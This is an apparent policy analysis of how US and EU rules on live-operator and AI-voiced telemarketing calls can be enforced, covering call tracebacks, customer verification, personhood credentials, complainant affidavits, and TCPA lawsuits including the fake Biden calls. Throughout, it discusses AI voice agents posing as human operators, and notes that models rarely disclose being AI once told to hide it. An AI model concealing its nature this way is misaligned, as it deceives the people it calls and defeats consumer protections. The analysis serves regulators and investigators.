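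The group conducted 5,014 tracebacks in 2024, including some of scam calls by live people. Federal, state and local agencies referred over 800 of the 5,014. The group also received 330 subpoenas and other investigative demands. A state investigator with complaints about the roofing company's calls could use a referral or an investigative demand to identify the provider, then require the provider to name its customer.

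Callers have found ways to keep a traceback from reaching them. The group describes companies that impersonate legitimate providers, and providers that say they can't find the call in their records. In 2024, 77 providers failed to answer at least three requests each. When callers use a hacked account, the traceback ends with an innocent business. Providers blamed compromised systems or accounts in about 7% of completed tracebacks that year.

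Criminals can also use a SIM box, a device that holds many mobile SIM cards and makes a campaign look like calls from ordinary mobile phones. TNS, which analyzes call traffic for telephone companies, cites this kind of fraud as one reason trust in A-level attestations is declining. A roofing company that wants customers to call back has little reason to disguise its calls this way, so tracing should work better against businesses than against scammers.

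The location of a call's source affects whether an enforcer can act on a traceback. TransNexus' *ITG traceback observations in 2025* reports that fewer than 10% of that year's tracebacks ended abroad, compared with about half in 2020, which suggests that US subpoenas can reach more of the records. However, the figures rely on providers' stated locations, and the group also found providers using stolen identities.

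A completed traceback identifies a provider and its customer, but not who or what spoke on the call. Sometimes the provider has that information too. Telnyx, for example, supplies the telephone number, the connection and the AI on one platform, and advertises tools that follow a call from beginning to end. If a traceback leads to such a provider, the investigator should ask for its voice-agent records in the same demand as the customer's name.

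### Checking customers before they call

Telephone companies could collect some of this evidence before a campaign begins. US rules already require the provider that originates a call to know its customers, but leave it to choose how. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) on customer verification, adopted on April 30, asks whether to require specific checks:

- Every new or renewing customer would give a name, physical address, government-issued identification number and alternate telephone number.
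- High-volume customers would also state what they intend to use the service for and the internet address from which they will call.
- Providers would check high-volume customers against documents such as corporate records and proof of a physical address.
- Providers would keep the information for four years after the customer leaves.

The FCC also proposed a base penalty of $2,500 per call for providers that fail in their duty to know their customers. If that applied to all 30,000 of the roofing company's calls, the base penalty for one day would be $75 million. By comparison, the FCC had proposed fining Lingo $2 million, about $500 a call, for breaking the attestation rules on the fake Biden calls. The threat of the new penalty would give providers a strong reason to turn away suspicious customers, though the actual penalty could be very different from the base amount.

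Replies on the FCC's expanded Know Your Customer proposal were due July 27, according to Roth Jackson's *FCC Sets Comment Deadlines in the Expanded Know Your Customer Rulemaking Proceeding* (2026). The FCC does not appear to have adopted the proposal by early December. On November 19, it adopted a separate measure that barred several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US telephone numbers, Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?*. Telecompaper's *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones* describes new certifications for internet-calling providers that want such access. Those rules control who can obtain numbers but do not require a provider to identify the business behind each campaign.

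If the FCC adopted the April proposal, an investigator who traced the roofing company's calls would find a verified name and address. The stated use could help too, but the notice's examples (marketing, education and political campaigns) don't show who will speak. A provider could also ask high-volume customers whether AI will speak on their calls. If a company answered no and its invoices later showed 7,200 minutes of AI speech, it would have a false statement on file.

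Liu and Quintin (2026) object that the FCC's plan would have providers collect large amounts of personal information from everyone who wants a telephone number, and would still fail to stop unwanted calls. Their article, *The FCC's Spam Call Proposal Is Just a Data Collection Scheme*, appeared on the website of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The privacy objection is strong for ordinary customers, who would have to trust their provider to protect an identification number for years, but weaker for a business that makes 30,000 calls a day. The FCC asks whether to apply stricter requirements to high-volume callers, and a rule limited to them would cover nearly all the campaigns relevant here.

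### Proof at the microphone

A different approach is to prove that speech is human as someone speaks. OriginStory, a project from researchers at Arizona State University, was a winner of the Federal Trade Commission's Voice Cloning Challenge in April 2024. People's throats and mouths move when they speak. OriginStory's microphone uses sensors to measure signals from the speaker's body along with the sound. If the two match, the system marks the recording as human speech.

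The honest caller adds this mark, whereas the developer of a voice generator adds an AI watermark. The roofing company could give its operators these microphones and offer the marked recordings as evidence. A loudspeaker playing an AI voice into the microphone should fail the test, because no throat or mouth moves with the sound.

A resident could check the mark only if it survived the telephone network, and engineers have struggled to make AI watermarks that do. An investigator wouldn't need it to survive the network, because the company could save each introduction directly from the operator's headset. The investigator could then check a sample of the files against the dialing log.

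A human mark alone would not show that someone is speaking live, because an operator could record one introduction and the company could play it 30,000 times with the mark intact. To prevent this, the system would have to sign the time and a call identifier along with the speech. Otherwise the mark could appear on calls like the British avatar calls, in which nobody was speaking live.

Any rule that relied on such microphones would also need an alternative for some workers. A person who speaks through an artificial larynx might produce body signals that the sensors aren't designed to recognize, and someone who types replies for a computer to read aloud would produce no matching speech.

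The prize was for a promising idea and doesn't show that the microphone works all day in a noisy call center. There is no public sign that call centers have adopted it. Companies can't yet be expected to have this proof, so enforcers should not hold its absence against them.

### A person exists, approved or is speaking

Developers of digital identity systems have worked on the related problem of how a website can tell whether an AI agent has a real person behind it. Their systems can support three claims: that a person exists, that a person approved an action, and that a person is speaking now. The live-person rule needs proof of the third, but most of the systems offer proof of one of the first two.

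| Evidence | A person exists | A person approved this action | A person is speaking now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-level attestation | No; the customer may be a company | No | No |
| Personhood credential | Yes | Not by itself | No |
| World ID linked to an agent | Yes | Shows a link to the agent, not approval of each call | No |
| Signed payment authorization | Shows that someone controlled the signing key | Yes, within the signed terms | No |
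| OriginStory recording with a signed time and call identifier | Yes | No | Yes, at that microphone and time |

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. An issuer, such as a government, would check applicants and give each person at most one credential. The holder's device would store the credential and could prove to a website that it is valid.

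The device would use a different pseudonym for each website. A site could recognize a returning credential and stop one person from opening a thousand accounts, but two sites couldn't compare their records to track the same person. The researchers based the design on what they thought AI could not do, which was break good cryptography or turn up in person to collect a credential.

If the roofing company's operators had such credentials, each could unlock one at the start of a shift, which would prove that the company had real people available. But the company could still let a voice agent do the talking afterward, and the resident's ordinary telephone couldn't check the credential anyway.

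A telephone company could make better use of the credentials by counting the calls made with each one. By the staffing audit's figures, an operator can introduce at most 840 calls in a seven-hour shift. If every introduction had to carry a credential, the telephone company could automate the audit by blocking any credential that appeared on more than 840 calls in a day. The roofing company would then need 36 credentials to make 30,000 calls.

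### Credentials that people lend or sell

The company might rent those credentials instead of hiring operators. An operator who earns $20 an hour costs $140 for a seven-hour shift. A voice agent at 10 cents a minute could give the same 840 introductions for $28, so the company would save money by renting a person's credential for less than $112 a day. Many people might accept much less, since lending a credential costs them nothing.

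Adler and colleagues recognize that people may lend, sell or lose their credentials. Issuers can make misuse harder by setting expiry dates and periodically rechecking holders' identities. Those measures would limit the damage from a stolen credential, but someone willing to lend theirs could repeat the identity check whenever asked.

World ID, which already issues credentials, uses a stronger check. When someone enrolls, a device called the Orb photographs their eyes, and the system compares their iris patterns with those of earlier applicants so that nobody can enroll twice. An app can later ask the holder for a selfie and compare it with an image from enrollment, which makes the credential hard to use when its owner isn't there.

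But the owner could look at the camera and then let an AI talk. The provider could tie the check more closely to the introduction by requiring a selfie before every call. At three seconds each, 840 selfies would take 42 minutes of the shift. They would still show only that the employee was present just before the introduction. World's Deep Face tool, which checks people on video calls, comes closer to what a live-person rule requires because it can keep checking the person who appears to speak, but it needs a camera, which an ordinary telephone call doesn't have.

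### One person behind thousands of agents

For businesses that want people to delegate tasks to AI, the credential's purpose is to show that an agent acts for a real person. Adler and colleagues list this as one use of their proposal. World ID's developers have also extended their system so that a verified person can link an AI agent to a World ID.

One person could link thousands of agents, but the designers say a website can recognize the agents' shared pseudonym and apply one limit to all of them. This works for a shop that allows each person two concert tickets, because the shop only needs to limit how many tickets the person gets, however many agents ask.

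It works less well for the live-person rule. Suppose an employee named Jane links 50 voice agents to her credential. Each can prove that Jane is a real person, even when she is away from her desk. A limit of 840 calls a day would restrict the volume, which was one of the live operator's functions, but Jane would hear none of the refusals. Her part in those calls is no greater than a clicker agent's under the earlier test for a meaningful human role.

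### Signed approval

Payment companies need evidence that a customer approved a particular purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, provides this evidence through digitally signed documents called mandates. Suppose a homeowner asks an AI agent to buy gutter guards. If the homeowner is present when the agent finds some, they review the exact items and price and sign a cart mandate. If they don't want to wait, they can sign an intent mandate in advance, with instructions such as a maximum price, and the agent can buy guards that meet those instructions.

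The shop can keep the mandate and present it if the homeowner later denies the purchase. The signature shows that whoever controlled the homeowner's key approved those terms. Someone who had taken the homeowner's unlocked phone could also have signed, so the strength of the evidence depends on how well the key was protected.

A telephone company or regulator could apply the idea to live introductions by having the operator sign a short statement after each one, giving the time, the number called and the resident's answer. An investigator could then compare the signatures with the shift log and question the operator about particular calls. An operator who signed for 30,000 introductions in a day would have made many false statements. A signature would still not prove that the operator spoke, because the operator could sign for a call that an AI had introduced.

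An operator who signs a mandate after hearing each answer at least takes part in every call, but one who signs a single mandate at 9 a.m. to approve all of that day's calls has only given the AI its instructions and hasn't introduced anyone.

Signed approval may be more useful when it comes from the resident. Whether a call is legal under federal law can depend on whether the person called gave prior express consent, and companies often have to prove this with a record of a web form that anyone could have filled in. A mandate signed on the resident's telephone could show which company they had agreed to hear from, whether they had agreed to an AI voice, and when they had agreed. It would show consent without showing whether the caller was human.

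### Privacy and exclusion

Requiring every caller to have a credential gives its issuer power over who can work or speak by telephone, and creates records that someone might misuse. People may also react strongly to such a credential. In March 2024, Spain's data protection authority ordered the project behind World ID, then called Worldcoin, to stop collecting personal data in Spain while the authority investigated complaints.

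World's developers reply that the Orb sends the images to the user's phone and doesn't keep them. They also say the system splits the iris codes it needs for comparison into encrypted pieces held by separate organizations. Although these measures reduce the harm from a leak, they don't help a call-center worker who objects to having their eyes scanned but needs the job.

Adler and colleagues suggest having several issuers, so that no single government or company controls access and people can choose a method they trust. This also helps people who have no passport or can't use an iris scanner. But each additional issuer could give the same person another credential. If the limit were 840 calls a day for each credential and five issuers each gave Jane one, she could cover 4,200 calls a day. The provider would then have to accept fewer issuers or lower the limit.

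Operators may not want to give their names to angry strangers. With pseudonyms, a resident could learn that a real person had unlocked the credential without learning who it was. An investigator would need to know the operator's identity to obtain their testimony. The company should therefore keep a confidential record of which employee used each credential, and a regulator should be able to obtain it when a dispute arises.

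## Enforce the rule when the caller denies using AI

A company's records can show that it had too few operators to introduce its calls, but an enforcer usually needs a complaint before it has reason to request those records. A resident who mistook an AI for an employee won't know to complain, and one who suspected AI can't prove it. Large campaigns will still produce some complaints, and a court can then order the company to hand over evidence of who spoke. No court appears to have published a decision based on an AI posing as the live operator. Enforcers therefore have to rely on cases about recordings and on recent lawsuits that courts have not yet decided.

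### What a Minnesota complainant must swear

After one substantiated complaint, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office generally contacts the caller and describes the alleged violation. After complaints from at least three people about the same caller, it may ask the caller to sign an assurance of discontinuance, a written promise to stop. If the caller doesn't sign promptly, the office may sue and ask a judge for a temporary restraining order.

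Each complainant must sign an affidavit that covers six points:

1. The date and time of the message.
2. A recording of it, if one exists, such as a voicemail.
3. Evidence of who the caller was.
4. A statement that nobody in the household had requested or agreed to the message.
5. A statement that no live operator obtained consent immediately before it.
6. A statement that nobody in the household has a current business or personal relationship with the caller.

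The fifth point causes the difficulty. Suppose the roofing company's voice agent calls a resident in Minneapolis, introduces itself as Jane, gets consent and starts the recording. If the resident thought Jane was an employee, they can't truthfully swear that no live operator asked for consent. An honest affidavit would say that one did, and the company could use it in its defense. If the resident suspected Jane was an AI, they can swear to the suspicion and the reasons for it, but they don't know whether it is correct.

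The office could fix this without new legislation, because the affidavit comes from its own policy, which it has reserved the right to depart from. It could accept a statement such as "A voice calling itself Jane asked for my consent, and I don't know whether Jane was human." The office would then have to investigate the fifth point itself.

A complaint is much easier to make when the company's system leaves its message on voicemail, because the resident can truthfully swear that nobody obtained consent first and can attach the recording. A company trying to avoid complaints would set its agent to hang up when it reaches voicemail.

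### How many complaints a campaign produces

A company can't count on fooling everyone. If its agent introduces 30,000 calls a day and one resident in a thousand notices the AI, 30 people notice every day. Most of them will hang up and not complain, because they would have to find out who called and take the time to sign an affidavit. The table uses an assumed rate of one complaint for every 50 people who notice.

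| Calls introduced a day | People who notice each day | Days until three people notice | Days until three people sign affidavits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.5 | 6 | 300 |
| 5,000 | 5 | Less than 1 | 30 |
| 30,000 | 30 | Less than 1 | 5 |

Under these assumptions, one call in 50,000 leads to an affidavit. People complained about the two British avatar campaigns roughly three times as often, but those complaints didn't require anyone to notice an AI or swear to anything. The difference between the rows matters more than the exact figures. A large campaign could reach Minnesota's threshold within a week, while a small one might run for most of a year before reaching it.

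The larger campaign would have made about 150,000 calls by the time the third affidavit arrived. But the office may contact the company after the first affidavit, which would arrive after a day or two on average.

### Why complaints alone do not prove AI use

Residents also suspect human callers of being AI. Suppose a rival roofing company employs enough people to introduce 30,000 calls a day, and one resident in 2,000 wrongly thinks the employee is an AI. If one in 50 of those residents signs an affidavit, the rival will accumulate three affidavits in ten days, compared with five days for the company using AI.

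After ten days, both companies have passed the threshold. If one in ten large campaigns uses AI, the chance that a campaign with three complaints uses it is still about one in ten. Waiting for more complaints doesn't solve this, because only suspicious people complain, and their number also depends on how irritating the sales pitch is and how many older people are on the call list.

The content of the complaints can be more useful than their number. For example, three strangers might separately report that "Jane" repeated a question in exactly the same words, which employees rarely do. Even a mistaken complaint gives the investigator a specific call to check against the company's shift log.

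### Penalties and private suits

A company that expects only a small penalty might treat it as a cost of using AI. Minnesota's statute lets the attorney general recover a civil penalty of up to $50,000. The statute doesn't specify whether that limit applies to each call or to the whole case, but its reference to one penalty from a person "found to have violated" the sections suggests the whole case.

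On that reading, the penalty for 30,000 unlawful calls is at most $1.67 a call. At the earlier example prices, replacing operators with voice agents saves $2,333 on a day when people answer all 30,000 calls. The savings would cover the maximum penalty in about three weeks. The state can also seek penalties under its general consumer law. A court order to stop the calls may cost the company more than the fine.

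| Law | Who can act | What the company faces |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota device law | Attorney general | Court order to stop; up to $50,000, plus penalties under the general consumer law |
| Minnesota device law | Injured residents | Damages |
| California utilities statute | Public Utilities Commission | Fines; disconnection of telephone service |
| California consumer statute | Attorney general; injured residents | Fines; damages |
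| TCPA | People who received the calls | $500 a call, or up to $1,500 for willful or knowing violations |

The Minnesota device law sets no fixed damages for each call, so a resident who sues under it would probably have to prove a loss. Few people lose much money by answering a one-minute call.

In California, the threat of disconnection stopped William Bland from using autodialers. The Los Angeles Times' *Court Won't Let Autodialers Off the Hook* reports that an annoyed homeowner responded to Bland's recording by leaving a name and number. When Bland's carpet-cleaning business called back, the homeowner knew whom to report to the telephone company. Fletcher records that the company warned Bland in May 1994 that it might disconnect his telephones, and that he stopped using the machines immediately. He brought his legal challenge later.

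The warning worked without a trial because nobody disputed that a machine had made the calls and that no person had introduced them. If a telephone company received the same complaint about an AI introducer today, the business could reply that Jane was an employee. The telephone company would then have to decide whether to cut off a paying customer based on the complainant's impression of Jane's voice.

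California's consumer statute had a different weakness. The attorney general's office had sponsored it, but an official declared in Bland's case that the office had never enforced it against anyone operating these machines. The court dismissed Bland's challenge to the statute because there was no real threat of enforcement.

Federal damages for 30,000 calls that violate the TCPA would be far larger, at $15 million, or up to $45 million if the violations were willful or knowing. They can also threaten a very small business. In a Nevada case described in Duane Morris' *Nevada Federal Court Certifies A $3 Million Dollar TCPA Class Action*, a real estate agent sent 1,983 prerecorded voicemails to 983 mobile numbers over two days, without records of consent. On March 13, 2026, a judge let the owners of those numbers sue as a group for up to $2,974,500.

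Group suits make the TCPA a serious threat, since few lawyers would take on a company over one $500 call. But a judge has to approve the group first. *TCPA Tracker* reports that a federal court in Pennsylvania refused in another case because it was too hard to determine who belonged to the group.

### What a plaintiff has to allege

A person who sues under the TCPA must describe facts that make it plausible that the call used an artificial or prerecorded voice. If the complaint lacks those facts, a judge can dismiss it before the company has to hand over any evidence.

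Two cases involving the insurance company Assurance IQ show how much detail a complaint needs. In 2023 a federal judge in Washington State dismissed a claim from people who had simply asserted that the calls were prerecorded (Inside Class Actions' *Court Finds Naked Assertions Cannot Sustain TCPA Claim* (2023)). Douglas Blair later sued the same company, alleging that the voice on a call he answered sounded "unnaturally perfect" and that he had received identical voicemails at 10:02 a.m. on three different days. Judge Evanson allowed the main claim to proceed (Manatt's *Timing, Content and 'Unnatural' Voice Allegations Keep TCPA Suit Alive*). She dismissed the request for triple damages because Blair had not alleged facts showing that the violations were willful or knowing.

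In June 2026 a Kansas judge also accepted as sufficient a plaintiff's allegations of repeated, nearly identical, generic voicemails, some cut off mid-sentence, according to TCPAWorld's *SAME MESSAGE. SAME NUMBER. SAME RESULTS* (2026). Another plaintiff cited the defendant's website, which promoted software for leaving "voicemail drops" (TCPAWorld's *DENIED!* (2026)). Someone who suspects that the roofing company uses AI should therefore save copies of its advertisements and job postings, and any customer testimonials from the supplier of its voice agent.

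These clues fit recordings better than they fit conversational AI. A voice agent can change its wording on every call and hesitate like a person, so a plaintiff may not find identical messages or an unnaturally perfect voice. A plaintiff who noticed nothing artificial about the voice has nothing to allege about it.

A plaintiff also has to connect the call to the company being sued. Faegre Drinker's *W.D. Texas Dismisses TCPA Claims at Pleading Stage* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal judge in Texas dismissed a claim over calls selling solar products because the plaintiff hadn't plausibly shown that the unidentified telemarketers worked for the defendant. A resident could express interest, as Bland's homeowner did, and see who calls back.

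Whether a live person spoke first may decide a federal case as well as a state one. Burr & Forman's *Illinois District Court Holds Introduction of Prerecorded Message During Call* describes a man who spoke to a live operator, then heard a recording when the operator tried to transfer him. The recording was a notice not to transfer his number because it was on the do-not-call list. The court found no TCPA violation because it read "making" a call as placing or starting it. If other courts agree, a company that convinces a judge that Jane was human could defeat both the federal and Minnesota claims.

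### What the company can be made to produce

Once a claim survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiff can use discovery, the stage when each side must give the other relevant evidence. State investigators can often demand records before they sue. Both should ask the company to commit to a specific account of the call, because a general denial is hard to disprove.

| The company's answer | What to request |
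|---|---|
| An employee introduced the call | The employee's name, shift record and testimony; the audio of that call |
| A contractor made the call | The contract and invoices; the contractor's call records; the name of its AI supplier |
| Nobody kept a recording | The supplier's logs and transcripts; the company's rules on deleting records |
| We use AI, but only for incoming calls | The agent's instructions; its billed minutes, compared with incoming calls |
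| The resident agreed beforehand | The consent record, with its date, telephone number and wording |

The agent's written instructions may be the best evidence. If they tell the software to call itself Jane, give the company's address and ask for consent to play a recording, the company will find it hard to claim that it never meant an AI to introduce calls. Investigators should also demand early on that the company and its suppliers preserve records, because a supplier may delete audio after a few weeks.

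### Who has to prove what

The ordinary civil standard of proof applies to TCPA cases, as the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) confirmed in the lawsuit over the fake Biden calls. The plaintiff has to prove that the voice was artificial or prerecorded. Courts generally treat consent as a defense, so the company has to prove it.

Minnesota's statute is less clear about who must prove that there was a live operator. A state lawyer could argue that the word "unless" in its ban creates an exception, and that a company relying on the exception should have to prove that the operator existed. The company is better placed to prove this because it knows whom it employed, and the resident heard only a voice.

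The company could argue that the lack of a live operator is part of the violation, so the state must prove it. The attorney general's affidavit supports that argument, since it has complainants swear that there was no live operator. A court could still require the company to produce some evidence of an operator, such as a name, before the state has to prove there wasn't one. Otherwise, a company could benefit from keeping no records.

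### Lawsuits over AI-voiced calls

The closest recent case is *Baus v. Allstate Insurance Company*, filed on November 9, 2026. Levine (2026) describes the allegations in *Allstate Sued Over AI-Voice Insurance Sales Calls*. Baus, a Washington State resident, says that in November 2022 he received a call from "Lisa with Consumer Insurance Association" offering savings on car insurance. Odd pauses, out-of-place phrases and identically repeated questions led him to conclude that Lisa was artificial. The same day, an employee of a local Allstate agency called him back about a quote. Baus told the agency that the earlier caller was an AI and asked it not to call again, but he says three more calls followed.

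The agency later identified InboundCD as the company that supplied the lead. InboundCD's lawyer admitted that the company had called Baus but denied that it used an artificial or prerecorded voice. The court may therefore have to decide whether Lisa was a live speaker, based on Baus's memory and whatever records survive after four years. In 2022, Lisa could also have been a soundboard, with a person choosing which recorded clips to play. Under the FCC's reading, that would also have been unlawful without prior consent.

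Baus also claims that the defendants broke Washington's ban on automatic dialing and announcing devices and its requirement that telephone salespeople identify themselves and their company within 30 seconds. A Minnesota court would face the same dispute over Jane's voice as the one over Lisa's, though Baus's case is not about whether an AI can be the live operator.

In other new cases, the company may find it hard to deny using AI. Rachel Grant sued Credit One Bank on the same day as Baus. Her voicemails came from "Taylor, your secured AI assistant", according to *Credit One called noncustomers with a prerecorded AI voice* (Richards, 2026). Her complaint lists 15 calls meant for someone else, from more than a dozen numbers. If the messages were as she alleges, the bank will probably argue about consent or liability rather than whether Taylor was human.

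A second suit against Allstate, filed in Illinois, concerns calls in July 2026, including a voicemail from "Eliza with Allstate". In Michigan, the lender Mortgage One Funding faces claims of over $5 million for allegedly using artificial voices to sell refinancing (Inman's *Class Action Accuses Lender Of Unsolicited AI-Generated Cold Calls* (2026)). A Massachusetts man is suing Cambridge Honda over repeated calls asking to buy his car. Kalmowitz's *Honda Dealer Sued For 'Obnoxious' AI Robocalls* (2026) describes the calls as prerecorded. Law360's *Mass Tort Firms Hit With Suit Over AI Solicitation Calls* reports that a Michigan law firm and two affiliates face a claim that they used AI calls to find clients.

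The number of suits suggests that plaintiffs' lawyers see AI voices as a promising target. It doesn't show that the claims are true. Most such cases end in settlement, which would leave the live-operator question undecided.

Some plaintiffs are bringing other kinds of claims. In *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*, a California restaurant customer alleges that a voice agent secretly intercepted and transcribed her calls, according to Holland & Knight (2026). This kind of claim concerns who was listening to the call, so it doesn't require proof that the voice fooled anyone. A Fresno resident might bring a similar claim against the supplier of the roofing company's agent.

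### The fake Biden calls

The New Hampshire calls of January 2024 are the most fully documented AI-voiced campaign on public record, from the first complaint to the attempt to collect the fines. Nobody disputed that the voice was artificial, because the White House confirmed the next day that President Biden had not recorded the message. Investigators therefore had to find the caller and make him pay, but they did not have to prove that the voice was AI.

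The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) sets out the events. On Saturday, January 20, the political consultant Steve Kramer sent a script to an acquaintance, a street magician who knew how to use AI. The magician used ElevenLabs' software and returned two audio versions within about 75 minutes, for $150. Kramer sent the audio to the company Voice Broadcasting with a list of likely Democratic voters. He also chose the caller ID number, which belonged to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party who was running a campaign to write in Biden's name.

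Voice Broadcasting had placed 9,581 calls by 7:12 p.m. on Sunday. The first confused recipient phoned the displayed number at about 6:17 p.m., and ten more calls came in by about 8 p.m. The former party chair went home from dinner to deal with the problem and reported the calls to the state attorney general on Monday morning.

Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because the number was fake. But a traceback led to Lingo Telecom, the provider that had put many of the calls on the network. Lingo named its customer, Life Corporation, whose equipment Voice Broadcasting had used. Seventeen days after the calls, on February 7, Life identified Kramer as the client in its answer to an FCC subpoena. The magician told his story to NBC News on February 23, and Kramer publicly admitted responsibility three days later.

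The subpoenas produced the emails containing the script, the recording and the instructions for the calls. An investigator looking into the roofing company would want the equivalent documents from the company's voice-agent supplier.

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024 for displaying a false number with intent to defraud and cause harm. It assessed $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls it verified, then doubled the total because his conduct was so serious. As Inside Global Tech's *FCC Fines Political Consultant $6 Million for AI-Based Deepfake Robocalls* (2024) notes, the FCC did not accuse Kramer or Lingo of breaking the TCPA's limits on robocalls. The FCC ruled that those limits cover AI voices only after the calls were made.

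Lingo, which had vouched for the false number, settled with the FCC in August 2024 for $1 million, half the proposed fine, and agreed to a compliance plan. JD Supra's *Lingo Telecom Enters Consent Decree Over Use of AI* reports that the payment was due in four installments.

In the criminal case, a jury acquitted Kramer on June 13, 2025, of all 22 counts, 11 for felony voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate. He had admitted arranging the calls. According to the Associated Press' *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* (2025), the defense argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary. It also argued that Kramer had not impersonated a candidate, because the message never named Biden and Biden wasn't a declared candidate in that primary.

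Three voters and the League of Women Voters won a civil suit against Kramer. He never responded, so the court treated their factual allegations as true. It held him responsible for calls that Voice Broadcasting and Life had placed for him. His acquittal didn't prevent this, because the civil claims used different laws and a lower standard of proof. Each voter was entitled to $500 under the TCPA and $2,000 under state election law, and the court tripled each voter's total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly.

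All three voters had realized that the call wasn't from Biden, and they voted. They still recovered damages, so a resident who sees through an AI voice doesn't lose the right to sue.

| Proceeding | Result | Amount | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC against Kramer | Fine for false caller ID | $6 million | Kramer refused to pay |
| Voters against Kramer | Default judgment | $22,500 | Kramer refused to pay |
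| New Hampshire against Kramer | Acquittal | None | None due |
| FCC against Lingo | Settlement | $1 million | Lingo agreed to pay in four installments |

Insurance Journal (2025) reported in December 2025 that Kramer would pay neither the voters nor the FCC. The FCC can't collect fines itself and must rely on the Justice Department to sue, but no such suit against Kramer appears to be public. By 2019, the FCC had collected $6,790 of the more than $208 million in robocall fines it had imposed since 2015, according to a Wall Street Journal count cited by techyes (2019).

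### Whom the rule can discipline

Bland, who needed customers to be able to reach his business, stopped calling when the telephone company threatened to disconnect his lines, whereas Kramer ignored a $6 million fine. The roofing company is more like Bland because it has premises and a reputation, and must reveal its name to sell a roof. A live-person rule can deter such a business even if the state rarely proves a violation, since the company risks a lawsuit, an order to stop calling, and testimony from employees that they never introduced the calls.

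Businesses that buy sales leads are harder to discipline because they, like a local insurance agency, may honestly not know whether their supplier's callers are people. But the New Hampshire court's reasoning about agents suggests that hiring someone else to place the calls doesn't necessarily protect the business. Before accepting any leads, a compliance officer should obtain a written statement of who or what speaks on the supplier's calls and the right to inspect recordings.

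Fraudsters have little reason to obey a live-person rule, because they are already breaking more serious laws. Many also use false names or call from countries where US judgments are difficult to enforce. Regulators can instead put pressure on the phone companies that carry the calls. On February 6, 2024, the FCC announced that other providers could block all traffic from the phone company Lingo if it didn't deal with its illegal calls within 48 hours. *FCC Seeks $4.5M Fine Against Fla. Provider Over Robocalls* (Cole, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the agency sought $4.5 million from a Florida provider for letting in foreign robocalls that appeared to spoof banks' numbers. The FCC didn't have to prove in either case whether a human or an AI was speaking.

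## Choose between repairing the rule and replacing it

If a legislature keeps the live-person rule as it is, enforcers will have to prove in each case that the caller was software and then argue about what counts as a "natural voice". The legislature could repair the rule by defining "live person" and requiring records, or replace it with other duties. No single replacement does everything the live person did. Requiring consent before the call limits the number of calls most, while requiring an AI to identify itself mainly helps the people who answer. A human introduction is still worth keeping for people who haven't agreed to automated calls, provided the company has to show that it took place.

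### Six options

The second column of the table refers to the live person's five functions: limiting the number of calls, hearing refusals, judging whether to continue, making disclosures, and giving people someone to hold responsible.

| Option | Functions it preserves | Cost to honest callers | How an enforcer would find a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover any AI-voiced call | All five, if only a human can make the introduction | Wages for every introduction | Compare calls with staff |
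| Make AI identify itself | Disclosure | Lost sales | Compare a recording with the AI supplier's logs |
| Require consent before any automated call | Limiting calls; refusal, in advance | No automated cold calls; record keeping | Ask for the consent record |
| Name a person who answers for each campaign | Responsibility | One manager's time and legal risk | Question that person |
| Limit or charge for calls | Limiting calls | Falls mostly on large campaigns | Count calls in telephone companies' records |
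| Require proof of a human that doesn't rest on voice | Responsibility; limiting calls, if each credential has a daily limit | Equipment, and workers' privacy | Look for missing or overused credentials |

Most of these options treat an AI's call differently from a human's, so a company can still escape them by insisting that Jane is a human employee. Only a rule that applies to both kinds of call avoids that dispute. A legislature could, for example, require consent for every cold call from a company that places more than 1,000 a day. But that would also restrict companies and campaigns that employ people to make their calls, and courts upheld the existing rules partly because callers could still use live speakers.

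### Widening the definition

A Vermont bill shows how easily a legislature can copy California's gap. *An act relating to notification of robocalls that use an artificial voice* (Vermont General Assembly, 2026) repeats California's natural voice announcement almost word for word and copies the state's definition of the device. An AI that talks with the resident throughout would therefore probably fall outside the bill, despite its title. The General Assembly has recorded no action on the bill since sending it to a committee on January 29, 2026.

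Even lawyers can miss the gap. Mondaq's *AI Telemarketing Calls* tells businesses that California requires consent before "the AI or prerecorded message", but section 2874 mentions only prerecorded messages.

Pennsylvania chose a broader definition of a robocall, which has included "prerecorded or artificial voice calls or messages" since October 19, 2026, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Pennsylvania Strengthens Telemarketing Protections* (2026). The definition still applies only if the caller uses an automated dialing system, so callers may be able to avoid the law by dialing by hand, as in Minnesota.

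A legislature could cover generated speech no matter how the caller dials. But that rule would also cover a diner whose AI assistant phones a restaurant to book a table, and a person who speaks through a synthesizer. The legislature would therefore need to add exceptions and specify that an AI can't make the required live introduction.

### Laws that make an AI identify itself

The European Union has the broadest duty. Article 50 of its AI Act requires providers of systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. McCann FitzGerald's *One Month to Go* lists voice assistants among the systems covered. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026, whatever the system's risk category (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026).

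The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the Act in July, postponed other duties but not this one, as COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains that the regulation did give providers until December 2 to add machine-readable marks to synthetic audio and other output, but only for systems already on the market before August 2.

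Article 50 puts the duty on the company that provides the AI system, so a European regulator can deal with one supplier instead of thousands of its customers. This works only if the supplier builds the notice so that customers can't switch it off, because AI models rarely disclose that they are AI once a customer has told them to hide it.

The United States has no equivalent. In August 2024 the FCC proposed requiring callers who use an AI-generated voice to say so at the start of each call, and to mention AI when they ask for consent (Federal Register, 2024). The FCC also asked whether a special tone or icon should mark these calls, and whether the notice would add anything useful, since callers must already identify themselves.

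As of early December 2026, the FCC appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal. It has shifted its focus to telling people who is calling, the subject of its *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Robocalls* (2025). The same initiative would loosen some existing rules. Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* reports that the agency is considering changes to the telephone number callers must give in prerecorded messages.

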